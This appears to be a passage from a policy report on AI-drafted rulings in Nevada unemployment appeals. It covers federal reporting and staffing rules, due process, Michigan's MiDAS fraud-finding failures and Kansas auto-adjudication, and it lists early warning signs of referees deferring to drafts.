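| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* emphasizes that about seven in ten answers are missing. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required answers to these questions only for fully deployed high-impact uses. Many of the missing answers may be for tools that are not yet in use.

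The answers that agencies did give are more worrying. They reported completed testing for 45 of the 127 uses with an answer on testing, and an appeal process in place for 16 of the 128 with an answer on appeals. Some listed pre-deployment testing as "in progress" for tools already in use, which is odd. Some agencies may have answered voluntarily for unfinished tools, or written their answers before the April deadline. Nobody has audited the answers, which are all the agencies' own descriptions.

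The inventory's totals include 56 uses of AI in benefits processing, but do not show how many of those are high-impact or how many draft or summarize text.

Some drafting may not have its own entry in an agency's AI inventory. OMB lets agencies report common commercial tools in bulk for tasks such as writing first drafts, summarizing long reports and transcribing interviews, unless the use is high-impact. For first drafts, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) gives only the product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a range of 1 to 100 users. An agency that decided its AI drafts were not a principal basis for rulings might report them the same way, and a claimant who checked the inventory would not learn that the drafts existed.

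### Why Nevada is outside the memorandum

M-25-21 applies to agencies in the federal executive branch and to AI that others develop or use on their behalf. Nevada runs its own unemployment program under state law. The state's employment department is not a federal agency, even though federal money paid for its tool. Ho and colleagues likewise treat OMB's requirements as not applying to the states.

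State policy, including Nevada's own minimum rules, fills only part of the gap. Some other states address testing directly. California tells agencies to test models before deploying them, and New York calls it unacceptable to use AI without thorough accuracy testing. Ho and colleagues found that such state guidance is often less comprehensive than the federal rules.

### Staffing rules for unemployment programs

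The most specific federal condition on Nevada's tool may be the Social Security Act's requirement that states use merit-based personnel systems. The original 1935 act left states free to choose their own staff. Congress added the requirement in 1939 to keep political appointees out of benefit offices, after reports of patronage and weeks-long delays in payment.

The U.S. Department of Labor now reserves "inherently governmental" work for these merit staff. A January 2021 letter to states, which Ho and colleagues analyze, lists four such tasks:

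- advising a claimant about eligibility in her own case
- analyzing facts in order to determine eligibility
- making the determination
- directly supervising people who do any of this work

Nevada's tool analyzes testimony and documents and proposes who should win, which looks very much like analyzing facts to determine eligibility. Ho and colleagues conclude that many such state tools do work reserved for merit staff.

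Nevada could reply that the referee, a state employee, still makes the determination. It could add that a rule about personnel does not apply to software, a possible loophole that Ho and colleagues raise for food assistance. The second reply is weaker because it would let a state automate every decision without breaking a rule meant to keep those decisions with public employees. The 2021 letter also specifically forbids automated determinations of fraud and overpayment.

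By contrast, an older Labor Department handbook, from 2012, accepts that some states issue certain determinations automatically, as long as the facts lead to only one conclusion. The absence case would not qualify, because the worker and her employer disagree about whether she phoned. But a draft that left out her testimony about Denise could make the case seem to qualify.

Wisconsin faced this uncertainty during the pandemic, when it used a Google model to clear holds on unemployment claims. The model could release a payment or leave the claim for staff, but could not deny a claim. State auditors still recommended that Wisconsin ask the Labor Department for written assurance that the tool met the staffing rules. They also criticized the state for relying on its initial tests instead of monitoring accuracy.

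The letter's legal force is uncertain. The Labor Department issues such letters without the public comment process that binding federal rules normally require, and Ho and colleagues note that a court once rejected part of one for imposing a duty that was not in the statute. States must also meet the federal deadlines for appeals. A state with too few referees may miss them unless it uses automation, which could break the staffing rules.

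Some agencies try to satisfy the staffing rules by having a merit employee make the final decision in every case. A contractor's report for the food assistance program interprets that program's rules this way. Nevada's planned signature would meet this standard. However, Ho and colleagues consider review at the last stage inadequate because it cannot correct flaws in the tool's design and lets agencies buy tools that their staff cannot understand.

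### Due process without a testing rule

The US Constitution also bars states, including Nevada, from taking away benefits without fair procedures. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case, courts weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of a wrongful loss and the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost.

Ho and colleagues argue that this test implicitly requires agencies to evaluate their AI tools, since nobody can weigh a risk that the agency has never measured. Nevada's 90 percent standard does not include a comparison with unaided referees, which a court would need to judge whether the tool had raised the risk. Further evaluation could show whether an extra safeguard, such as a second referee for disputed testimony, would prevent enough errors to justify its cost.

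This is an argument for what courts should require, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no existing law explicitly imposes such a binding duty. They also point out that agencies rarely evaluate their human systems so carefully. A rule that applied only to AI could favor a slow and inaccurate office over a better one that uses software.

Courts may also treat software output as an internal step in a benefit decision. In a case over Michigan's automated fraud system, a federal appeals court viewed the software's fraud findings this way in 2023, and ruled for the officials because they had not violated clearly established law. The remaining plaintiffs lost money only months or years after those findings, following notices and a chance to appeal. Nevada could describe an AI draft the same way, since a claimant loses nothing until the referee signs.

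A Nevada worker would have an argument that the Michigan plaintiffs lacked, because Nevada uses AI to draft the ruling on the appeal, the step that was supposed to correct the automated system's mistakes in Michigan. If the Nevada referee upholds the original denial, the Board of Review can decline to hear the case.

An agency that avoids new technology can also violate due process. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a 2024 case about food assistance in Missouri, applicants lost benefits for missing interviews that were almost impossible to schedule because the agency was understaffed. The federal judge ordered the agency to report its call waiting times and the share of denials caused by missed interviews. Ho and colleagues see this order as a model for cases about AI. A worker who successfully challenged Nevada's process could ask for a similar order requiring the department to report how often its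 referees correct wrong drafts.

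## Whether drafting tools repeat earlier automation creep

It is too early to know whether referees will gradually hand their decisions over to drafting tools. As of December 2026, Nevada's referees may not have signed any AI drafts. But Nevada's plans already include one step toward handing over decisions, and software in other benefit programs has gone further.

### From a suggested answer to a final decision

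Before language models could write rulings, some agencies already let software decide cases, while others used it only to advise officials. In "Technological Due Process" (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that the difference was smaller than it looked, because officials who trust a computer's suggestion tend to make it their final decision. She wanted hearing officers to explain in detail why they had relied on a system's output. She also warned against automating decisions that call for discretion. Misconduct rulings require discretion because a referee has to judge whether a worker showed substantial disregard for her employer's interests.

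For a drafting tool, automation creep would consist of steps that an outsider could observe:

1. Referees treat the draft as the default and change it only when something looks wrong.
2. Managers assign more appeals to each referee because checking a draft seems quick.
3. Experienced referees leave, and the others rarely write a ruling unaided.
4. Referees have to justify changing a draft but not signing one.
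5. The agency lets rulings in easy cases go out without review.
6. In the remaining cases, the signature becomes a formality.

The steps could come in a different order, and an agency may have a sensible reason for each one.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan shows how much harm the later steps can do. Its unemployment agency was short of money after the 2008 financial crisis and owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. State auditors had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, partly to detect fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS handled cases dating back to 2007 without human backup from October 1, 2013 to August 7, 2015.

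After a fraud finding, someone who had received $10,000 in benefits had to repay it with a $40,000 penalty and interest, as Kohl explains in *Automated Stategraft*. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, adds that the agency sent findings to outdated addresses. Claimants who did not appeal within 30 days could no longer contest the merits, even if they never received the finding. The state had meanwhile laid off many of the agency's staff.

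The agency later reviewed its own findings in two stages. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports the results of the first stage, and MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) covers the results of the full review.

| Review | Fraud findings | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| First review, December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
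| Full review, August 2017: computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, August 2017: computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Full review, August 2017: total | 62,784 | 70% |

Many accounts give only the 93 percent figure, which comes from the smaller first review, and Kohl applies it to more than 60,000 findings. The better overall figure is 70 percent.

The number of people wrongly accused is less certain. The full review covered 49,910 people, and the agency upheld some of the findings. Carr and Kohl both put the number of wrongly accused at about 40,000. But the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) used the same figure for residents whose cases the agency was still reviewing, before it knew how many findings were wrong.

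That agreement settled a federal lawsuit in early 2017. In August, the agency announced $20.8 million in refunds. A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought compensation for the wider damage, including foreclosures and bankruptcies. It ended in January 2024, when Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. The federal appeals court, however, ruled for state officials in 2023.

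According to Kohl, Michigan designed MiDAS to work without human oversight from the start, so it is a poor example of gradual creep. The 22,589 findings that also went to an investigator are a closer comparison with AI drafting, because a person worked on each case. The agency still overturned 44 percent of them, nearly 10,000.

That figure does not show how often investigators missed an error, because the review covered only cases that ended in a penalty and that nobody appealed. It left out every claimant whom an investigator had cleared. The investigators may also have received different kinds of cases from those the computer handled alone, but they still failed to catch thousands of false accusations.

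### Defaults, caseloads and lost practice

Nevada's plan gives referees a draft in every appeal, but they may not always defer to it. In the studies of editing, physicians often sent faulty drafts unedited, while other health professionals ignored most drafts and Colorado's adjudicators usually edited theirs. These results justify concern that referees will accept drafts by default, but they are not enough to predict how referees will behave after a year with the tool.

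Adjudicators can also come to rely by default on an AI-written version of the rules. Ohio's adjudicators used to look up rules in a 470-page policy manual, and the state has now used a language model to produce a plain-language version. StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026) reports that this cut research time by about 30 percent and that Ohio requires people to verify AI output. If the shorter version left out an exception, adjudicators who had stopped opening the original could apply the wrong rule to many claims, though Ohio has not reported this happening.

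Some evidence shows caseloads rising, but it comes from courts. Shenzhen's court credits its AI system with a sharp rise in cases per judge. Nevada's department, by contrast, now expects each review to take longer than it first estimated. Whether managers raise quotas may depend largely on how much time an agency promises to save. They have little reason to do so in Ohio, which expects its manual to shorten claims processing by about 5 percent, but much more reason when an agency claims that appeals are "four times faster."

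Job cuts followed automation in Michigan, but none of the accounts of Nevada's tool mentions a plan to cut referees. Another fear, so far unconfirmed, is that a referee who mostly edits drafts may become less able to build findings from conflicting testimony, and so less able to notice when a draft has done it badly. Colorado's trial could not have detected this, because its adjudicators switched between working with and without the tool every week. Nevada's department expects the tool to train referees. Both could happen, since a referee might learn more law while getting less practice at judging witnesses.

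### Who has to explain

The clearest warning sign in Nevada's plans is that the department will investigate when a referee disagrees with an AI draft. Some Chinese judges already face similar scrutiny when they reject AI sentencing advice.

The department has good reason to review disagreements, because they can show where the tool fails. But the arrangement reverses Citron's proposal, under which officials would explain why they relied on the machine. In the absence case, a referee can sign the drafted denial without explanation but may have to explain to colleagues why they believed the worker.

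An agency could keep the benefit of the investigations and remove most of the pressure by also investigating a random sample of drafts that referees left unchanged. It could also have referees state which testimony they relied on for each disputed finding, whether or not they changed the draft. That would take a few minutes per appeal and make it harder to sign a draft unread.

### Kansas and the easy cases

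Some agencies already let software finish claims that look simple. *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (PYMNTS, 2026), a July summary of a Route Fifty article, reports that machines handle "auto-adjudication" in Kansas's new unemployment system while workers focus on cases that need human judgment. Auto-adjudication normally means software decides a claim without an adjudicator. PYMNTS does not specify which claims the software decides, whether it can deny benefits or how often it is wrong.

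Other accounts of the Kansas system do not settle these questions. StateTech's *How Kansas Used AI, Cloud and Data to Modernize Constituent Services* (2026) lists chatbots, transcription and help with programming among the department's uses of AI, but not deciding claims. The Kansas Department of Labor's staffing plan for 2026 does not mention auto-adjudication either. The software may apply only fixed rules, which the department might not regard as AI. Kansas asked for bids on the system in early 2021, before most agencies had given generative AI much thought.

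Software that approves claims only when the facts allow a single answer resembles the automatic determinations that an older federal handbook accepts. Automatic denials in disputed cases would be far harder to defend. Kohl reports that the U.S. Department of Labor has since barred states from letting fraud-flagging systems make determinations without human review.

PYMNTS also reports that training for new employees fell from eight weeks to two. According to StateTech, this change applied to customer service staff, who no longer have to memorize hundreds of system codes, so it is not evidence that adjudicators are losing expertise.

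Kansas still plans to employ 20 to 25 adjudicators in normal times. The pressure to automate more would come in a recession. In March 2020, new claims in Kansas rose about thirtyfold within two weeks, from 1,820 to more than 55,000. The staffing plan's minimum for a crisis is 35 adjudicators, less than twice the normal number. The department could hire more, but many of the extra staff would be temporary or on contract. The agency would then be tempted to let software decide more kinds of claims alone, while less experienced people handled the rest.

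Kansas and Veterans Affairs are not known to issue AI-drafted appeal rulings without review, although Veterans Affairs software does grant some survivors' claims. Unreviewed rulings from drafting tools are still only a fear. They would be especially risky if an agency used the drafts to decide which appeals were easy, because a draft that omits testimony can make a disputed case look simple.

### Whether the signature still means anything

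Michigan responded to the MiDAS scandal by requiring staff to review every accusation of fraud. Bridge Michigan later reported that a lawyer named Paris was getting calls every day from people with problems similar to the earlier ones. These are one lawyer's impressions and do not show how carefully staff reviewed the accusations, but they suggest that adding a reviewer may not fix a system that keeps producing bad cases.

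Nobody can yet say whether referees' signatures on AI drafts will become a formality, because no benefit agency appears to have published the share of errors in these drafts that referees catch.

### Safeguards that Michigan lacked

AI drafts offer some protection against a repeat of MiDAS because they give reasons that anyone with the record can check. A worker who reads that she "gave no notice" at least knows which finding to dispute. When claimants challenged MiDAS's accusations, according to Carr, their lawyers found that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support the accusations.

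She has also had a hearing. Many people accused through MiDAS learned of the finding too late to answer it, whereas a Nevada referee questions both sides before signing anything. The referee may remember Denise even if the draft does not mention her. This protection is weaker if the referee reads the draft weeks later, and it does little for a claimant who missed the hearing.

Michigan's agency also made money from its mistakes. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, and MIRS News Service links that growth partly to MiDAS. An ordinary misconduct denial brings in no penalty, so an agency has less to gain from tolerating wrong denials.

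Nevada delayed its appeals tool after tests revealed faults, and it abandoned a separate AI project for invoicing. Michigan, by contrast, let MiDAS make fraud findings without human review for nearly two years. Kohl quotes the vendor as saying that the state considered turning it off only once newspapers had made it a big enough issue. Nevada's caution is encouraging, but it came before launch, and withdrawing a tool is harder once an agency has set its caseloads and staffing around it.

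### Why a finished ruling may be riskier than a score

An official who wants to deny benefits because of a score or fraud flag still has to find the facts and write the reasons, and may discover in doing so that the evidence is weak. Even so, thousands of wrong findings survived in Michigan in cases that the computer had only started and an investigator had then handled. A full draft already contains the findings, reasons and outcome, so the referee can do as little as sign it.

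Written reasons can make a draft easier to check, but they can also make a bad ruling harder to recognize. The lack of evidence behind MiDAS's accusations helped lawyers expose them. If a language model had written up each accusation, citing details such as a pay record or a missed form, many would have looked like ordinary disputes about evidence. A court could then have deferred to any finding that had some evidence behind it.

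Errors from a drafting tool may also be more scattered. MiDAS produced so many fraud findings that the total alone was suspicious. Kohl notes that it decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the two previous decades. By contrast, a tool that wrongly denied benefits in three of every hundred appeals would barely change the monthly totals.

### Early signs

For each step, an agency can watch for a change that would appear well before a scandal. Each change could also have a harmless cause, which the agency would need to rule out.

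| Step | Early sign | Harmless cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The draft becomes the default | Referees leave more drafts unchanged but catch no more planted errors | The drafts have improved |
| Caseloads rise | Managers raise quotas before anyone has timed a careful review | The agency has saved time elsewhere, such as in scheduling |
| Referees lose practice | They do worse on appeals they decide without a draft | Those appeals were harder |
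| Changes need justifying | Referees change fewer drafts after an investigation | The investigation led to a fix in the tool |
| Easy cases skip review | The agency exempts one type of appeal from review, then adds others | Blind audits found the exempted rulings sound |
| The signature becomes a formality | Referees sign drafts faster than they could read them | They had read the drafts earlier, outside the software |

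Quotas and staffing plans may be the earliest sign of automation creep, because managers often set them before referees receive the tool's first draft. They are also easier for outsiders to obtain than software logs. If a budget already includes savings from the tool, that is a reason to ask how long the agency expects a referee to spend on each draft.

Claimants' lawyers and legislators can also monitor a tool's results. Michigan's penalty fund passed $69 million about a year after MiDAS started, and the system ran without human backup for months after that. For a drafting tool, the comparable figure is the share of appeals that workers win. If that share falls sharply after launch while the mix of cases stays the same, the agency should have referees decide a sample of the denied appeals again, using the recordings but not the drafts.
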